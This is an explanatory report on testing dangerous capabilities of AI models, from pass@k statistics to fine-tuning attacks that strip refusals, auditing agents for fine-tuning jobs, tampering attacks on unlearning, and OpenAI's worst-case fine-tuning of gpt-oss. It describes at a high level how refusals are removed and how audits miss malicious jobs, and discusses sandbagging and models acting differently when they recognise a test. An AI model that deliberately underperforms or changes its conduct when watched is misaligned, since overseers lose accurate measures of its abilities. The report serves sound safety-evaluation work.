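pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k tries that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 tries and the tester wants pass@3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten tries, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Simply putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 49%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

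The choice of k can change the conclusion. Opus 4.6's near-perfect result on Cybench was at pass@30, while Anthropic reported 66% at pass@1 on CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks. Because k differs, we can't tell from these scores which set was harder for the model. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money an attacker has. A large k is realistic for a hacker, who can run code and see at once whether it works. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that it was wrong, so pass@1 or pass@5 is more informative in that case.

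When the model never succeeds (c = 0), the estimator gives zero for every k up to n, however few tries the tester made. It is more useful to calculate how large q, the chance of success on each try, could be without making such a run of failures surprising. In 300 independent tries, the chance of no success is (1 − q)^300, which equals 0.05 when q ≈ 0.01. If q were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on q is about 1%.

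Even a 1% success rate per try matters, because an attacker may try more often than the tester did. At q = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The test is therefore consistent both with a model that can't do the task at all and with one that would almost certainly do it for a persistent attacker.

| Tries by the tester, all failures | Upper bound on q | Upper bound on an attacker's chance in 500 tries |
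|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Automated tests can reach 30,000 tries. Experts and trial participants can't, so their failures will always leave a wide margin.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past GPT-6 Astra's refusals, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though. A model that lacks a crucial fact will fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. A chat provider can also limit k, the number of attempts, by closing the account of someone who makes the same forbidden request 20 times. No property of the model can set that limit.

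### Why the results are lower bounds

When a model fails a test, the testers may just have used it badly. Even a simple setting can affect the score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer, Opus 4.6 scored 55% at its lowest effort setting and 65% at its highest.

Tools can matter much more. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of AI software run faster. With an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than twice what it achieved with the standard one. Testing only with the standard scaffold would have missed more than half of that speed-up, and users may build better scaffolds after release. Further training is an even stronger form of elicitation, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that testing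 only inputs and outputs can't assess the risks of modifying a model.

Testers can also mistake refusals for inability. When Anthropic compared copies of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, the later ones did worse on three tasks related to weapons of mass destruction because they refused to answer. A copy that didn't refuse scored highly on all three.

A less familiar problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic had another model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of this. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to fade during training and found eight cases among about 200 tasks. It could explain six. The other two, again related to weapons of mass destruction, looked harmless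 after a brief investigation. But Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape checks like these.

A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual. To check this, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Opus 4.6's internal activity that are associated with being tested. The model's scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, but in simulated conversations it became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. So test recognition may distort estimates of how reliably this model refuses more than estimates of what it can do. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, which is that suspecting a scenario is artificial may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, the suspicion would help in real use too.

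All this makes it hard to show that a model is below a threshold, especially once it passes the rule-out tests. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out mark on all six tasks in one computational biology set. Anthropic could then no longer use its automated tests to show that the model was below the company's next threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which is substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Relying mainly on the uplift trials and expert red-teaming instead, it judged that the model was still below the threshold, with "a substantial degree of uncertainty". It warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". By June, Anthropic described the equivalent biology judgement for Mythos 5 as much less clear.

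David Krueger has said that tests can show danger but not safety. According to the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he was talking about superintelligent systems and did not expect any amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. The same reasoning applies to current models if "safe" means that no user could ever get dangerous help. But a chat release only requires the developer to show that the expected harm is below a limit, and thousands of failed attempts by well-equipped testers are evidence of that, though not proof.

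## Testing what a fine-tuning service enables

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can train a model to refuse less, whereas a chat user has to find a way around its refusals. The customer can also train the model to have new knowledge and skills. These raise an attempt's chance of success (p in the formula for R), and weaker refusals lower the share of attempts that the provider stops (d). The developer estimated p and d in the chat tests for a model that users couldn't change, so it has to measure both again.

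### What customers can change

Most customers use fine-tuning to teach a skill. Thinking Machines cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, after fine-tuning a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. An attacker would want a model that is good at finding them. Fine-tuning now takes little effort to set up. In July 2026 Thinking Machines had its Inkling model write, run and evaluate a fine-tuning job on itself, which taught it in about 27 minutes to answer without the letter "e".

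Customers can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave the model 330 requests for things that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, another harmless dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Meta's Llama 2 got worse in the same way.

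Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training during fine-tuning, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Refusals weakened more for malware and fraud than for most other subjects, which is another reason to estimate d separately for each kind of harm. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped only a little. The rate was 19.7% with 500 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

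Deliberate training does far more damage. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, worked with OpenAI to attack GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, through the fine-tuning service. After training on 340 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. The team estimated the total cost at under $245. GPT-4's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, so an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model much weaker. OpenAI added filters that made the attack harder, but the team's training examples still passed its checks.

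The checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service still had gaps two years later. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used the service to carry out eight published attacks on a group of models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight produced models that gave harmful answers. The researchers had chosen attacks that they could confirm worked, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

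### What the provider can still do

The provider first screens the training data, but determined customers can get harmful training past this check. Better screening catches the cruder cases. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged only 17, while GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst possible score.

Egler and colleagues tried to catch the harder cases with an auditing agent. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, tools for reading the training data, questioning the tuned model and the original side by side, and running a set of harmful requests. The agent chooses how to investigate, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider decides what score is high enough to block a job.

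The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones. With all its tools, it caught the malicious job in 56.2% of audits, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reading the training data alone caught 23.1%, and running the harmful requests alone caught 19.4%. The researchers chose only malicious datasets that pass ordinary moderation, so the agent would probably do better on a typical mix of attacks. The false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents a single alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. Some alarms also had a real cause, because harmless training had weakened the model.

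Suppose 10 of every 10,000 jobs are malicious. At these rates, the agent would flag about six of them, along with about 100 harmless jobs. Staff could review that many by hand, but about four malicious jobs would still go through, and the provider would have to catch them by monitoring how customers use the tuned models. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect and revoke an attack through a fine-tuning service but can do neither with open weights. They are right about revoking, but providers still can't detect attacks reliably.

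A provider can revoke a tuned model only while the weights stay on its servers. OpenAI keeps them there, and its *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models attacked in 2023. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow customers of Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to download their tuned versions of certain open models, which the company can then no longer revoke. Customers may not download the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. A developer that let every customer download a tuned copy of a new model would in effect be releasing the weights.

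The same terms allow Thinking Machines to review customers' data and use, and to suspend an account immediately for breaking its rules, but they don't require it to monitor anyone. A developer estimating d should count only the monitoring it actually does.

### Testing the service before it opens

Before opening the service, the developer has a red team use it as a customer would, with the same training options and the same checks on its data. The team should run some jobs on ordinary harmless data, to look for accidental damage, and others meant to remove refusals or teach a dangerous skill. The developer records which jobs its checks stop. It then takes the models produced by the other jobs and repeats the dangerous-capability tests it used before the chat release.

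A red team needs the same options as the service's customers, because fine-tuning services differ widely in what they let customers control. In 2023, researchers using OpenAI's service could only upload examples and choose how many times the model trained on them. Tinker customers write their own training loop and choose the loss function, the formula that measures the model's error during training. A red team working within OpenAI's 2023 limits would underestimate what a Tinker customer can do.

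To interpret the results, the developer compares the tuned model with the original and with the refusal-free version. Zhao and Dong (2025) report in *Jinx* that leading AI companies widely use refusal-free models as internal baselines. If a safeguarded model's harmful answers look like those of the refusal-free one, its safety training has failed. The same comparison works for a tuned model. The table below uses invented numbers. The original scores 10% on a dangerous-capability test because it mostly refuses, and the refusal-free version scores 40%.

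| Tuned model's score | Likely explanation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The refusals held, or the red team trained the model badly | Try other training before relying on the result |
| 25% | Some refusals remain, or the training damaged the model's abilities | Count refusals and wrong answers separately |
| 40% | The refusals are gone and the model learned nothing new | Base p on the refusal-free score, and leave refusals out of d |
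| 55% | The model learned a dangerous skill, or the refusal-free version understated what it could already do | Raise p, and test the refusal-free version again |

Thinking Machines made refusal-free versions of Inkling and ran them on its tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions gave no new uplift and stayed comparable to existing open models. The result is reassuring about lost refusals but is weaker evidence about new skills, which the developer has to measure by malicious fine-tuning.

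The developer also needs a value of d for the service. In the earlier invented example, the provider had to stop about 92% of would-be successes to bring fine-tuning under the limit. If an audit catches 56% of malicious jobs and the model no longer refuses, monitoring has to stop a little over 80% of what the audit misses. This assumes that a blocked attacker can't sign up again under another name, so a provider that checks identities can justify a higher d than one that accepts anyone with a credit card.

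### What tampering shows about prompts

Fine-tuning tests are useful even to a developer that plans to offer only chat, because they can bring out abilities that prompting has not. The best evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to delete one area of knowledge and leave the rest alone. They saved eight copies of the model at different points in each method's training and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65.

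Che and colleagues then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, two altered the model's internal activity as it ran, one deleted some of its weights (pruning), one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The researchers measured success with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best copy from four of the eight removal methods.

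| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Anyone who tested representation rerouting with these prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, since 28% is close to guessing. Fine-tuning showed that the model still had most of it. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps. The only method in the table that withstood tampering left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

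The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then provided a harder test, using a private prompt attack that the researchers building the defences hadn't seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models, and the number could fall further against prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The gentler kinds of tampering were more useful for predicting how well prompt attacks would work. Models vulnerable to pruning, altered internal activity or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict how a model would fare against its worst prompt attack. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering, a real but modest gain. They also found that three underlying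 patterns explained 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

They repeated the experiment on refusals, using eight versions of the same Llama model that other teams had trained to refuse and a ninth trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one method reliably predicted the success of the other.

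A test at a higher level of access gives a cautious estimate for the level below, as the ordering C(chat) ≤ C(fine-tuning) suggests. But a model that becomes dangerous after fine-tuning may still be acceptable for chat, where its refusals are intact and filters are in place.

The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold, because the ordering applies to the most anyone could get out of a model, while a test records only what one team managed. On the original Llama, the best prompt attack scored higher than the best tampering attack. All 65 models also came from the same small original, and most were successive copies from the same eight training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent confirmations. A developer testing a much larger model should also run its strongest prompt attacks.

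### The service as a stage of release

Thinking Machines' Tinker is a working example of a fine-tuning stage. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the service as a way for anyone to train models on their own data without hiring an infrastructure team. It opened with a waiting list in October 2025, and anyone has been able to sign up since December 2025, according to the company's *Tinker* announcement. Many of the models on it, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, already have public weights, so Tinker makes them easier to fine-tune but does not restrict access to them.

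Fine-tuning access wasn't a separate stage for Inkling either. Thinking Machines put the model on Tinker in July 2026 and published the weights the same day, while the company was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety behaviour. Inkling refused 78% of the harmful requests in FORTRESS, a test about weapons and violence, narrowly the best result among the open models the company compared. But that figure is for the model before any customer has trained it.

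Thinking Machines did use this stage for its next generation. On November 5, 2026, it offered Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with the weights closed and said it intended to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). A week is too short to learn much from customers' behaviour, but the delay gave the company a chance to cancel the irreversible step if the outside testers found a problem.

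Fine-tuning is easiest to get for models some way from the frontier. Thinking Machines says Inkling isn't the strongest model available, open or closed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 29.7% without tools, compared with 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and Google have also offered fine-tuning, as Egler and colleagues noted in 2025, but a provider can limit the service to its older or smaller models.

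Before OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, its public documentation listed no GPT-5-family model for fine-tuning, as a reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on the company's developer forum, confirmed in April 2026. The software company Tessl quotes an email in which OpenAI said it was closing the service because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so customers need fine-tuning less. By contrast, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, extended fine-tuning for current customers in February 2026, but only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

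If a company plans to publish a model's weights, offering a fine-tuning service first is its last chance to watch outsiders retrain the model while it can still switch their versions off. A company that never plans to publish the weights removes a risk by skipping this stage, though it loses some customers.

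## Testing what published weights enable

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what outsiders train the model to do, so it has to do that training itself before release. Because d is zero for published weights, the developer has to estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker can make or download.

Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". The best-documented example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

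### Why tests of the released version mislead

One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to search the web, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The first score reflected only the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

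Refusals can also look like incompetence. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, describes "soft refusals" by gpt-oss, which it used for comparison. Given a hacking challenge, gpt-oss sometimes outlined a general strategy without carrying out any of the steps. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and Meta thinks soft refusals may be part of the reason. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would have attributed those failures to lack of skill.

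Scores also depend on who runs the test. When Meta gave each model two basic tools and 15 minutes per try, gpt-oss solved 27.5% of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges within ten tries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports 49.5% for gpt-oss on Cybench. The two teams may have run and scored the challenges differently, but an attacker would use whichever setup works better.

Tse and colleagues list methods besides fine-tuning that someone with the weights can use, including editing or deleting parts of the model, merging it with another model, and training a new model to imitate it. They conclude that a developer has to consider a range of possible variants rather than a single product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a risk that no test of the open model's own skills would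 reveal.

### How the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. The team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published free software for measuring this gap.

The software removes safeguards in two ways. One is brief fine-tuning, in the harshest case on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, edits the weights to remove an internal signal that accompanies refusals, and needs no training. The software then measures compliance (the share of dangerous requests the model answers) and accuracy (the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects it gets right), and multiplies them:

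effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With safeguards in place, most complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%.

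If the smallest and largest models both comply with 95% of requests once their safeguards are removed, the small one scores 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and the large one 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. With safeguards on, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer that tested only safeguarded models would therefore see almost no increase in danger as its models grew. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

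The product is better for comparing versions of a model than for judging how dangerous a version is. The knowledge test has four options per question, so a model that answered at random and never refused would still score about 0.25. The questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, on which a model might do worse. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they studied only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

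They also found that removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while removing them by refusal ablation left it almost unchanged. A tester who used only fine-tuning could mistake the damage for a limit on the model's ability.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train an existing model much further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could build one would have less need of the release.

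Money alone doesn't separate those two kinds of attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the many experiments that come before a successful run.

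OpenAI wanted to find out whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI tested biology and hacking because it thought further training might bring the model to that level in both. It did not train the model for AI self-improvement, the third risk the framework tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to High there.

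### Removing refusals, then adding skills

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss an extra round of reinforcement learning to remove its refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using browsing data from one of OpenAI's research products. They also trained it on public and internal biology datasets, and on laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

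For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The model worked in a computer environment with standard security tools and a web browser. Many solutions are online, so the team blocked sites that contained them. It found no cases of cheating.

The team trained the model on challenges that were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. It used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Without this separation, a higher score might only have shown that the model had memorised the test.

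### What the training achieved

The table compares the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with the leading open models of mid-2025. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a refusal-free version of o3.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Below | About level | Above the baseline of about 20% |
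| Practical know-how in biology | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Errors in published protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the baseline of 54% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Below | Clearly above | Below the baseline of 36.4% |
| Four tests by SecureBio | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | No combined baseline |
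| Professional hacking challenges | About 3 points below | Not compared | Not measured |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | Not measured |

Testers at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also used manual red-teaming and longer design tasks, and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall. The fine-tuned model's one-point lead over o3 on practical know-how is too small to mean much.

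Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Testing a refusal-free version of this model with good tools would therefore have revealed most of what the more elaborate training did. The result may not carry over to other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of reinforcement learning, and an attacker might gain more by further training a model that had received less.

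Neither of those changes helped on the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed in more general ways, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Training on successful examples from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points.

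### What 367 tries means

An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They fitted their results to a version of the pass@k formula that doesn't assume independent tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^(k^α).

Here q is the success rate on a single try, and α describes how much each repeat helps. When α = 1, the tries are independent and this is the ordinary formula. When α is below 1, repeats help less.

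In an invented example where q is 10%, the chance of at least one success in independent tries would pass 75% on the 14th try. For the model to need 367 tries instead, α would have to be about 0.44. The 367 figure is extrapolated from far fewer tries, so the true number could be quite different.

Whether 367 tries would deter an attacker depends on the target. An attacker searching published source code for flaws can make every try in private, but one breaking into a live company network would probably set off alarms long before the last try.

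The simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, are closer to a real intrusion because the model has to chain several steps together. OpenAI used five and made 30 tries at each evaluation, and no model succeeded without hints. Thirty failures are still consistent with a success rate of almost 10% per try. OpenAI's paper implies that models made some progress with hints, but its model card reports that none solved any scenario even with them.

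### Errors in both directions

Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which also didn't get the same tools. They included a commercial research product, reportedly built on DeepSeek R1, to see what browsing might add. The uneven fine-tuning and tools make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so they don't undermine the finding that the release added little in biology. If a rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning, it would probably do at least as well after receiving it. Gpt-oss's 3-to-5-point lead on SecureBio's tests might shrink or vanish under equal treatment.

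Other weaknesses in the testing make gpt-oss look safer than it was, so the scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. The training data were small and patchy. They covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real examples of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. The tools were simple, though earlier research had found that systems that split work among several AI agents do better. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might gain more by putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

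For hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it didn't measure how much the release added to what open models could already do. CAISI's later figures suggest that gpt-oss was ahead of at least one important rival, DeepSeek R1-0528. It scored 49.5% against 35.5% on Cybench, and 42.2% against 36.0% on CVE-Bench, a test based on known software flaws. The models in these tests had not been maliciously fine-tuned, and both gpt-oss scores were well below those of the best closed models. But given these results, OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little is stronger for biology than for hacking.

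### How quickly the comparison went out of date

OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the study. SecureBio had already finished its tests by then.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. OpenAI used o3 as an example of a model below High, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking.

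Open models have also improved. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights within days. The testers gave the model access to a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking in June 2026, averaged step 11, while the best US models averaged 28.5.

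This network is not one of OpenAI's five, and it has no active defenders. But a model that finishes such an attack once in ten tries is much more capable than models that could finish nothing in 2025. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reports a similar change on its own long hacking tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025, and Kimi K3 has since solved some.

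Even these results may understate what the weights enable, because the assessment doesn't report any malicious fine-tuning and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. Refusals probably didn't lower the results much, since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. On a separate set of 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. These results don't show how much of that difference a skilled team could close with further training.

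A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would need new comparison models and harder tests. The result would also depend on whether the developer asked if its model was dangerous or only if it was more dangerous than Kimi K3, and choosing between those questions is part of setting the limit.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) to criticise its method before it finished the tests. METR, which published its own account in October 2025, reviewed a draft paper, details of the training data, and preliminary results from applying the method to another OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

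OpenAI required METR's recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

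METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those:

- correcting a test of protocol errors that had overestimated performance, and rerunning it on all the models
- training the model on data more like that test
- showing how scores change with more computation per question
- stating what resources the imagined attacker has
- separating failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability

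OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It said it makes the decision holistically, considering test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

A single test could have decided the result. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which covers errors in published protocols. If a model counts as High only when it beats experts on all four, a few points on ProtocolQA could change the classification. OpenAI's reviewers disagreed about the test. The model card describes an urgent recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.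 OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

Every model also scored below the expert baseline on the new test of unpublished protocols, so the conclusion depends less on ProtocolQA. But outsiders still can't check how far below High gpt-oss was. As a practical compromise, METR suggests that a company update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

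According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they called urgent. The card doesn't break these figures down by reviewer. METR says OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the rows in METR's own table add up to eight, which is still about half.

METR also points out that the study excluded the case where a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which someone else then misuses. Neither would need to match the attacker OpenAI imagined, because the start-up would supply the expertise and the other person would only have to download the file. OpenAI's tests don't cover a start-up with more resources than that imagined attacker.

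### What other developers publish

In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what three other major developers of open models had disclosed about safety testing. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but didn't report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a short safety evaluation covering subjects such as crime and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. As far as the team could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

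Meta published more in its later report on Code World Model, dated May 2026, which compares the model's scores for hacking, biology and chemistry with those of three other open models. Code World Model generally scored the same as the others or lower, and none of the four took over any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully.

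But Meta didn't use malicious fine-tuning, saying it had assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. That assumption doesn't fit open weights well, because an unskilled user can download a version that an expert has already altered. Meta says a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and that it plans to add it. Leaving it out may not have changed the decision for a model of 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but it could for a model near the frontier.

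Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Even the compressed version requires at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than ordinary home computers have.

The company ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge, on misuse in conversation and with tools, and on harmful requests in 17 languages. Unlike the gpt-oss models, which handle only text, Inkling also accepts images and audio, so some of these requests came as pictures or speech. Image input matters in a laboratory because a user could show the model a photograph of a failed experiment instead of describing it.

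Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. The company reached the same conclusion from the refusal-free versions.

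Inkling's general scores make this plausible. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it trailed GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, by about ten percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 63.8%, against 82.7% for GLM-5.2. A model this far behind another open-weight model in general ability is less likely to be far ahead of it in dangerous skills, though it could still be better in one specialised area.

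But Thinking Machines provides less evidence than OpenAI did. It describes training Inkling to comply with harmful requests but doesn't describe training it to be better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores for the dangerous-capability tests, before or after removing the refusals.

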